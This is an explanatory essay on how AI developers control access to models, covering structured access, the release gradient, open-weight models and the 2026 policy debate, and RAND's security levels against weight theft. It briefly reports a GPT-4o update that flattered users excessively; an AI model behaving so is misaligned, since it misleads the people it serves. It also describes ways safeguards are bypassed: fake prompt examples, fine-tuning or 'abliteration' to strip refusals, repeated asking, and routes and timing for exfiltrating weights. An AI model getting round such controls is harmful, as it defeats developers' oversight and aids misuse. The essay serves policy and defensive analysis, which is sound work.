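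Modification and reproduction controls stop people from getting around the use controls. If a developer publishes the model's weights, a user can fine-tune the model on the missing medical text. If the developer publishes the training code and data, a user can delete the part that penalises unsafe behaviour and train a new version. The developer therefore has to withhold the weights and training code, and protect its servers against theft. It may also limit the number of queries, because a customer could train a rival model on the model's answers.

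Shevlane contrasted structured access with selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information about a system and withholds the rest. Selective disclosure works well for facts, as when a hospital publishes the number of patients with a disease but keeps their names secret. It works badly for software because the same program can serve good and bad purposes. Shevlane wrote that there is "no sweet spot" where users know just enough to use a program only for good purposes. They either know too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

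His example is the chatbot from *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which Microsoft researchers trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They published the model and its training code but withheld the code that turned its token probabilities into replies, because the model occasionally produced toxic text.

DialoGPT could not generate any replies without this code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it to generate both polite and offensive ones. Finding a substitute was not difficult, because DialoGPT had the same architecture as GPT-2, and OpenAI had already published code for generating text with GPT-2. Shevlane acknowledged that people determined enough to find a substitute might be more responsible on average, but he considered this a very imprecise and insecure form of control.

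Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration website with controls on toxic text. The website was closer to structured access than the published model, because the researchers could choose who used it and limit its output without shutting it down. But these controls did not apply to anyone who had downloaded the model and found the missing code.

Selective disclosure has two further weaknesses. A developer cannot take back information after learning that it is dangerous, and recipients can pass it on. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connected the first to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are clear. With structured access, a developer can withdraw a model or restrict what it does once the harm becomes apparent. This prevents further use but cannot undo what people have already done with the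 model, such as sending fraudulent emails.

Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, because limiting a model's size is too imprecise a way to control its use, and nothing stopped people from modifying their copies.

Using a tool always reveals some information about it. Shevlane imagined an alien who drives a car for the first time and learns something about how it works without seeing its plans. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that testing software from the research collective EleutherAI let users determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API.

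### A chatbot that answers only mathematics questions

OpenAI did not want customers to build chatbots that would discuss anything, but its documentation suggested that one restricted to mathematics would probably be acceptable. Shevlane showed how a customer could build one by putting three sample questions and answers in the prompt. In the first two, the chatbot gives the mathematical terms for the long side of a triangle and for a whole number. The third asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 American presidential election, and the chatbot apologizes and says that it only answers questions about mathematics.

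The application adds the user's question to the end of this prompt and leaves the answer blank. GPT-3 then continues the text in the way the examples make most likely, which would be "nine" if the user asks for the square root of 81 and probably another apology if the user asks for the capital of France.

The prompt only makes an apology more likely and doesn't remove GPT-3's knowledge of elections or geography. Shevlane called it a "hope" that the model would generalise correctly from the examples. Some questions would be hard even for a person to classify. If a user asks how many letters are in the 1996 candidate's surname, the answer is a number, but finding it requires knowing who the candidate was.

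GPT-3 received the application's examples and the user's text as one passage, so a user could also write a fake example in which the chatbot answers a question about history, and then ask about the election. The passage would then contain one example of refusing such questions and one of answering them, and GPT-3 could not reliably distinguish the application owner's example from the user's.

The owner could get around the restriction even more easily by changing the prompt after OpenAI had approved the application. The prompt alone is therefore a weak control, and someone with a downloaded model could just delete it. Shevlane noted that OpenAI could in theory detect a changed prompt, because it could monitor the prompts that reached its servers. It could then suspend an application that was approved to answer mathematics questions but had started discussing politics.

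### Controls on a copy that the user holds

Some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to keep working when they lose their internet connection, so they cannot depend on a distant server. For these cases, Shevlane reviewed three ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

- **Obfuscation.** The developer trains a smaller and simpler model on the outputs of the original and gives users only the new one. This hides the structure of the original, and the smaller model is harder to adapt to other tasks.
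- **Sensitivity to change.** The developer adds weights that do not affect the model's performance unless someone alters them. As a simplified example, two added weights of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel each other out. If fine-tuning changes one of them by 1 per cent, they add up to 10 or −10 instead of zero, and the error may ruin the model's answers.
- **Encryption with a key.** The model performs well only for someone who has a secret key, which the developer can store in protected hardware. The encrypted weights also resist fine-tuning.

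Shevlane called local protection "an uphill struggle". An attacker with a copy of the model can work on it for as long as it takes, and the developer has no log that would reveal the attempt. A key restricts who can run the model, but an approved user can still ask it for anything without the developer knowing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* cites research that found many existing protections vulnerable to attack.

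Many university laboratories cannot afford to run servers or review applications. Shevlane proposed a shared organisation to do this for them, a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. It would host models from many developers, employ experts to decide who could use each model and for what, and monitor compliance. A spammer it rejected could not get around the decision by applying to another laboratory that used it. But many models' weights would be in one place, so a single theft could expose them all.

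Shevlane also suggested that developers could leave access decisions to a neutral third party, partly to answer the objection that structured access centralises power. Outside researchers could study a model's inner workings by sending the developer a program to run on it and receiving only the results.

### Solaiman's gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges the ways of releasing a model into six levels, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022. Irene Solaiman, who wrote it at the AI company Hugging Face, had earlier been first author of OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2.

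| Level | What people outside the developer receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement and selected samples | DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | An interface for programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
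| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, code, training data and documentation | The BigScience research community's language model BLOOM |

Shevlane recommended one form of release, while Solaiman compared the advantages of each form. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit it more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over the risks. Only the company that built a fully closed system can do research on it. Solaiman found that after GPT-2, developers increasingly closed or restricted their language models, especially the more powerful ones from large companies. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open.

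Staged release does not fit neatly on the gradient because it describes a schedule instead of a degree of access. A developer could move in stages from a hosted service to an API, as OpenAI did with its image generator DALL·E 2, or from a small downloadable model to a larger one. The similar scale that Bengio and colleagues used in 2026 has no separate level for staged release.

Solaiman treated the choice of who gets access, approved people or the public, as separate from the choice of interface. A developer can restrict a hosted service, an API or a download to selected people. She considered restricted downloads unreliable because researchers can pass the weights to colleagues, but thought they still created a useful barrier. API customers can also share a password, but the developer can cancel it.

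### What became ordinary practice

In June 2022, the AI companies Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations for deploying language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) lists four ways to enforce usage rules: limiting the rate of requests, filtering content, approving applications before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support.

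OpenAI abandoned general approval within five months. From October 2022, customers no longer had to wait for approval before launching an application, and from November they did not have to register it. OpenAI replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. The change made it easier for honest customers to start, but OpenAI might not discover a harmful application until people were using it. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still required OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence uses, and in 2026 developers again began approving users of their most capable models.

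By 2026, developers routinely followed the other three recommendations for models on their own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists monitoring and rate limits among the controls available to a developer that hosts its own model.

Customers could also fine-tune some models through an API without receiving the weights. Shevlane had expected developers to vet such changes for safety. But Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used a fine-tuning API to remove a closed model's safety training. A provider can detect this kind of attack and withdraw the altered model, so it keeps more control than it would if customers had downloaded the weights.

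Shevlane's proposal for independent decisions about access made less progress. In September 2026, Toh and Jain were still recommending that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions for access to different kinds of AI. They wrote that developers were still classifying their own models under frameworks the developers had published.

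## Models whose weights anyone can download (2022 to 2026)

Structured access works only as long as nobody publishes an equally good model. While OpenAI was still reviewing GPT-3 applications, other groups were building models that people could use without approval. In February 2022, EleutherAI published a language model with 20 billion parameters. In July, the BigScience community published BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. BLOOM's licence prohibited certain harmful uses, but BigScience could not see what people did with their copies or revoke their access.

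In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and tried to keep some control over the weights by offering them to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Torrent users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta could not stop the download by shutting down one server. Meta could no longer control who received the weights. Solaiman considered restricted downloads unreliable for this reason.

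Meta dropped the vetting for its next model, Llama 2, which it published in July 2023 for anyone who accepted the licence, including most businesses. A year later, it published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The leak may have made vetting seem pointless, and Meta had less to lose than OpenAI by publishing its models, because it made its money from advertising, not from selling access to them.

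In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which Bengio and colleagues describe as comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. According to Inc. Russia, R1's licence allowed commercial use and modification, so cloud companies could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek. Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026.

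In August 2025, OpenAI released two models with open weights, its first since GPT-2. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 141 on an index of general ability kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150, but it sold access to that model instead of publishing the weights.

### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the website Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a correction but could not make anyone install it.

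Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model from its own site. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere. Products built on the model also keep its flaws until the companies that made them replace it. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, without the closed models' developers seeing their attempts.

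A developer therefore has to judge a model's dangers before publishing it, including dangers that appear only after other people modify it. This is the Collingridge dilemma that Shevlane described, except that the developer cannot withdraw the model later.

### What happens to the safeguards

Users of a downloaded model can run it without its classifier and remove its refusals. One way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on examples of it complying with harmful requests. Another, called abliteration, alters the model so that it stops refusing requests of any kind. Both cost far less than training a model from scratch, because the model already contains the knowledge and only its responses to requests have to change.

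Most people who want an altered model don't have to do even this much, because once one skilled person has published an altered version, anyone can download it. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many are probably variants of the same few originals, but Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version.

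Casper and colleagues report that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards, so a business might remove some of them by accident. They also say that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Some recent models rarely refused dangerous requests to begin with. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but that the testers got past the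 refusals by asking again a few times.

SaferAI's result matters most for people with little skill, whom a refusal might have stopped. An expert attacker would have removed the refusals anyway.

### Positions on restricting open weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accepted that open-source software had brought great benefits, but thought developers could provide many of these in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers special access to a closed model. Their proposal applied only to the most capable models.

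In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk from tools people already have. If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, an assessor should ask whether a web search would explain it equally well, and whether existing defences would stop someone who followed the instructions. Kapoor and colleagues found that for most kinds of misuse, researchers had not collected enough evidence to make this comparison.

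The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It did not think the evidence justified restricting open weights, but it did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the most capable models and prepare to act if the risks grew.

Judging models by marginal risk has the same weakness as GPT-2's staged release. Each published model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next is compared, so small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises the total risk by 5 per cent, which a regulator considers acceptable. After ten releases, the risk has risen by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although the regulator never approved an increase of that size. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect.

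The dispute became much more public in July 2026, after Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

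The signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but asked policymakers not to respond with a ban. They argued that open models let more people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. In one recent example, Hugging Face had used open models to investigate a break-in after closed ones refused to help. Many signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed.

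Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied that the company had ever advocated banning open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build models more powerful than America's, which it could do without publishing any weights. Willison (2026) noted that Amodei also feared people misusing models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Amodei doubted the signatories' claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and said the opposite seemed at least as likely.

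Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too had a commercial interest in the outcome. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya called the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

OpenAI opposes a ban but also fears what people will do with open models. Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the release of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. He warned that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late September, Anthropic published a report calling GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, according to *MIT Technology Review*, cited in *Media Monitor* (2026).

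Seger, who had by then moved to the Tony Blair Institute, told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power. This is consistent with her 2023 paper, because restricting only the most dangerous models would leave the others open. But some of the supposed benefits depend on more than a licence. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the rector of the United Nations University points out that an open model can remain out of reach for people who lack the computing power and expertise to run it. Kimi K3, with its 64 recommended processors, is an example.

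American restrictions would also have a limited effect on models from China. Hedlin wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because he expects people to use Chinese ones if they have no good alternative. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and argues that government restrictions are a greater risk than the models.

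### How far open models lag

Withholding a model's weights keeps its dangerous abilities from the public only until open models catch up. Several groups have measured how far behind open models are by finding when a closed model first performed as well as the best current open one. Epoch compares models on its index, which combines results from many benchmarks. AISI gives models hacking tasks of varying difficulty and has them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of general ability and hacking. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

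| Who measured | What they measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general ability, 4 in hacking |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

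The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If the private tests are more accurate, the true lag may be twice Epoch's average.

The measurements also differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since fallen. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the lag in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch put it at about three months. The lag is short partly because some developers of open models train them on closed models' answers.

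Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures did not predict when open models would match them. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious result. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. GLM-5.3, published in August, was six to seven months behind and also still at the level of closed models from before April.

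### What defenders can do in four months

If an open model matches a closed one after four months, withholding the closed model's weights delays public access to its abilities by four months. The most capable models are still under their developers' control, but each ability soon becomes available without it, and may also become cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

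AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw in January, and an open model can do it in May. A browser maker that uses the closed model to find its own flaws, and needs two months to fix them and update its users' browsers, will finish in March, before the open model can find them. A hospital that needs six months to update its equipment will finish in July, after two months of exposure. Without the lag, the browser maker would have been exposed for two months and the hospital for six.

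This calculation assumes that defenders get the closed model in January and attackers don't. It also assumes that correcting a flaw only helps defenders, which is not quite true. When a software maker publishes the corrected code before sending the update to users, an attacker can study the correction to work out what was wrong. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published corrections to the web browser Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The more flaws defenders correct during the four months, the more corrections attackers can study, so defenders also have to deliver updates faster.

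An organisation can take some precautions without knowing which flaws an attacker will find. Bengio and colleagues list separating parts of a network, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest, and keeping backups offline. This work can begin before any particular model appears, and the same backups will help against the next model. Defenders will probably never catch up if they start from nothing each time a closed model improves.

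A four-month delay is much less useful against biological attacks. Companies that make DNA to order could check more of their customers in that time, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer. Without the quick remedy that Shevlane and Dafoe found in software security, the delay only postpones the danger, which strengthens the case for never publishing the model. But withholding it would help only if every other developer able to build such a model did the same.

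### Making open release safer

If publication is irreversible and refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering the training data, for example by removing texts about dangerous viruses. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that filtering can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Shevlane had pointed out that a user could still supply the missing texts. The user would first have to find them, however, and then train the model on much more than a few examples of compliance.

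Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. It also discarded many harmless documents, which could make the model worse at legitimate biology. Other attempts have had mixed results, and researchers who applied a filter to gpt-oss found it ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for general behaviour such as rudeness. Hacking is especially difficult to filter, because a model that can find flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker.

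Other researchers try to train models so that their safeguards survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining will defeat any such method, so the practical aim is to make removing the safeguards take a lot of effort. To measure that effort, developers have to attack their own models before publishing them. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss this way and reported that the versions it deliberately fine-tuned for harm did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is a much better test than counting refusals, but attackers can keep trying on the same weights for years, with methods that OpenAI did not have in 2025.

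Developers can also delay releasing a finished model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. The company gave selected security partners access first and used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it did not publish a smaller version in the meantime. Two weeks is enough time to fix some software, but not for a hospital to update its systems.

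DeepSeek went further in December 2026 with a policy that, according to Inc. Russia, sorts models into three levels for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. After routine checks, DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the best open models. A model that equals or surpasses them, but is still behind the best closed ones, needs a further assessment and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model matches the best closed systems in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights. If it can't, it may delay the model, limit its abilities or publish a different one.

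Like Kapoor and colleagues' marginal risk, the policy compares each model with those that already exist. If closed models improve, DeepSeek can therefore publish more dangerous weights without reaching its own highest level, a weakness that marginal risk shares. The policy does not commit DeepSeek to withholding any particular model. It also assesses access through the company's website and API separately from the release of weights, so DeepSeek could sell access to a model whose weights it considered too dangerous to publish.

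## Protecting model weights from theft (2023 to 2026)

DeepSeek's policy of withholding its most dangerous models works only if nobody steals the weights. The same is true of any decision to keep weights closed. A thief who copies them gets the fully trained model and can run it without the developer's controls. If the thief posts the weights online, the model becomes open-weight.

RAND published an interim report on the theft of model weights in 2023 and the full report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in May 2024. Its researchers interviewed about 30 people, including security staff at leading AI companies, national security officials and experts on disloyal employees. They listed the ways someone could steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what it would take to stop those attackers.

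### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

The list contains 38 attack vectors, or methods that would bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a weakness that somebody deliberately built into an encryption method |
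| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting a flaw in the software that runs the model |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up radio signals that a computer gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into the data centre with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with equipment before the company buys it |
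| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Spies and criminals have already used the great majority of these methods against other targets, and some of the cases RAND collected are mundane. A theft from the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport worker dropped a memory stick in the street. It held unencrypted security plans, including those for protecting the Queen.

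Better encryption at the office would not have prevented either loss. A company that spends heavily on one category gains little if it neglects another, because a thief needs only one way to reach the weights.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five numbered classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined each security level (SL) as the protection needed against the class with the same number. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

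| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Login with a second factor, encrypted weights, a record of who used them |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, tests by outside experts, a security team on call at all hours |
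| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few copies, approval by two people, restricted software for using the weights |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody ever alone with the system |

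The third class of attacker includes insiders, although a disgruntled researcher may have no budget and little hacking skill, and so not match the resources listed for that class. Insiders belong there because they already have access, and stopping them is about as hard as stopping a criminal gang. A company at SL2 has no particular protection against its own staff, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks at that level.

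SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. The number rises because a state may have a stock of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and could use one against each layer.

RAND defined each of the first four levels by a system that can "likely" stop the attackers that level is meant for. For SL5, it claimed only that a system could plausibly stop most of them, and it said in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

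### What the feasibility scores mean

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (above 80 per cent).

One row of the resulting table covers flaws in the machine-learning stack, the software and hardware used to train and run models. The software changes quickly and depends on a lot of third-party code. In December 2023, for example, a widely used Hugging Face library turned out to have a flaw that let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. According to RAND, an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, while the most capable state has more than an 80 per cent chance.

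In other rows, amateurs have a 40 to 60 per cent chance of tricking an employee, which takes little equipment. Placing an agent among a company's job candidates is much harder. Criminal groups have less than a 20 per cent chance, but a state that makes it a top priority has more than 80 per cent.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the thief, even if he needed several more steps, so a score of 80 per cent is not the chance of stealing the weights. The scores also assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1. If a theft took five independent steps and a state had an 80 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), although it could try another route after a failure. A low score for amateurs can understate the risk, because there are many of them. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 10 per cent chance,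 at least one would succeed 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

All these figures are expert estimates that nobody has tested by experiment. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND looked for the centre of their opinions instead of calculating an average, and overruled anyone who called an attack impossible when there were known cases of it. The experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals could do than about what states could do. They mostly agreed that they were uncertain about attacks specific to AI.

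The amateur's score for machine-learning software is probably the most out of date. An amateur no longer has to understand a flaw to exploit it, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, the entire budget of an attacker in the lowest class.

### The main defences

In its 2024 report, RAND named several measures that leading developers should adopt first. None was in wide use at the time, but RAND considered all of them feasible within a year.

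One way to protect weights is to keep fewer copies of them. Training leaves intermediate versions behind, and researchers make copies for experiments and forget to delete them, so a developer without central control over copies cannot be sure how many files it has to protect. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places and requiring several people, including a senior executive, to approve any new full copy.

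RAND also suggests that the developer reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, with at most 100 able to run their own programs on them under strict output limits, 50 able to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 able to copy them. Some of the experts thought these numbers were too high and wanted a total in the low tens. Others thought cuts on that scale were unnecessary or unworkable.

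The numbers matter less if most employees use the weights through a hardened interface, a program that performs certain calculations with the weights without revealing them. Designing one takes care, because even a function that returns a single weight, chosen by its position in the file, would let an engineer reassemble the model by calling it a trillion times. A safer interface for customers accepts text and returns only text. Hardened interfaces make research more difficult, because popular software for finding faults in a model or studying how it works needs to read all the weights.

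Confidential computing protects the weights while a chip is using them. Developers can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but in practice the chip has to decrypt them before using them, and an intruder who controls the computer could read them then. Confidential computing moves this step into a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip first proves its identity and shows which software it is running. It then receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the protected area, runs only code that the developer has checked and signed, and releases only the model's answer.

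The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) found that commercial products still did not cover physical attacks. The products also had no way to stop a thief from combining several permitted operations to leak the weights.

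Insider programmes guard against theft by people whom the other security measures let in. RAND recommends background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and an easy way for employees to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 per cent of American cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. Background checks do not stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, but monitoring how employees use the weights may expose such an outsider as well as a dishonest employee.

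### How long it takes to copy a model

The last main defence limits how fast data can leave. Security engineers call the unauthorised removal of data exfiltration, and its duration depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours, which is short enough to finish over a weekend while the office is empty. At one megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, giving the security team more time to notice.

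A thief may be able to shorten the transfer considerably. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per parameter, so he could compress the weights before sending them. He might not need all of them. Many large models consist of sections called experts, only some of which process any one token, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous by itself. He could also send different parts through several connections at once.

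| What the thief copies at one megabit per second | Time |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 93 days |
| The whole model, compressed to four bits per parameter | 46 days |
| A quarter of the compressed model | 12 days |
| A quarter of the compressed model, over ten such connections | 28 hours |

The limit therefore has to apply to all connections together. RAND advises developers to assume that the part worth stealing is at least ten times smaller than the file. At SL4, it recommends building the limit into the hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more data, because an intruder could change a limit set by software. These limits don't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so guards have to keep storage devices out of the room.

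A limit on outgoing data also does almost nothing to protect the key that decrypts the weights. A 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a millisecond to send over a one-megabit-per-second connection. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a discarded disk, needs only the key. The faint electrical or radio signals that a computer gives off are much too slow to carry a terabyte, but they could reveal the key.

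The experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. How disruptive a limit is depends largely on who uses the model. As an example for SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected installation each year to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. An answer generated at 100 tokens per second, with about four bytes to a token, uses 3,200 bits per second, so the installation could send about four answers at a time. This might be enough for a small research group, but not for a public chatbot, even if compressing the text allowed several times as many answers. RAND acknowledges that setting the right threshold needs more research.

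A limit can be useful even if it only delays a thief. If open models match the best closed ones after about four months, a thief who needs 93 days to copy a new model has it for only about one month before a similar open model is available to download.

### Standards for the third and fifth levels

The 2024 report described its levels as a rough guide rather than a standard. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* gave developers a much more detailed plan for one of them. It contains 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND adapted the controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue and designed them so that a company could introduce them gradually over six to 12 months.

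SL5 will take longer. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on work that companies must start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

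Thiergart and colleagues consider a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could disconnect the model from the internet. Their design keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", which are smaller areas inside an isolated network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and only tested and signed code can run there. When the model designs an experiment, it sends out a short plan, and less capable models run the experiment elsewhere on the isolated network.

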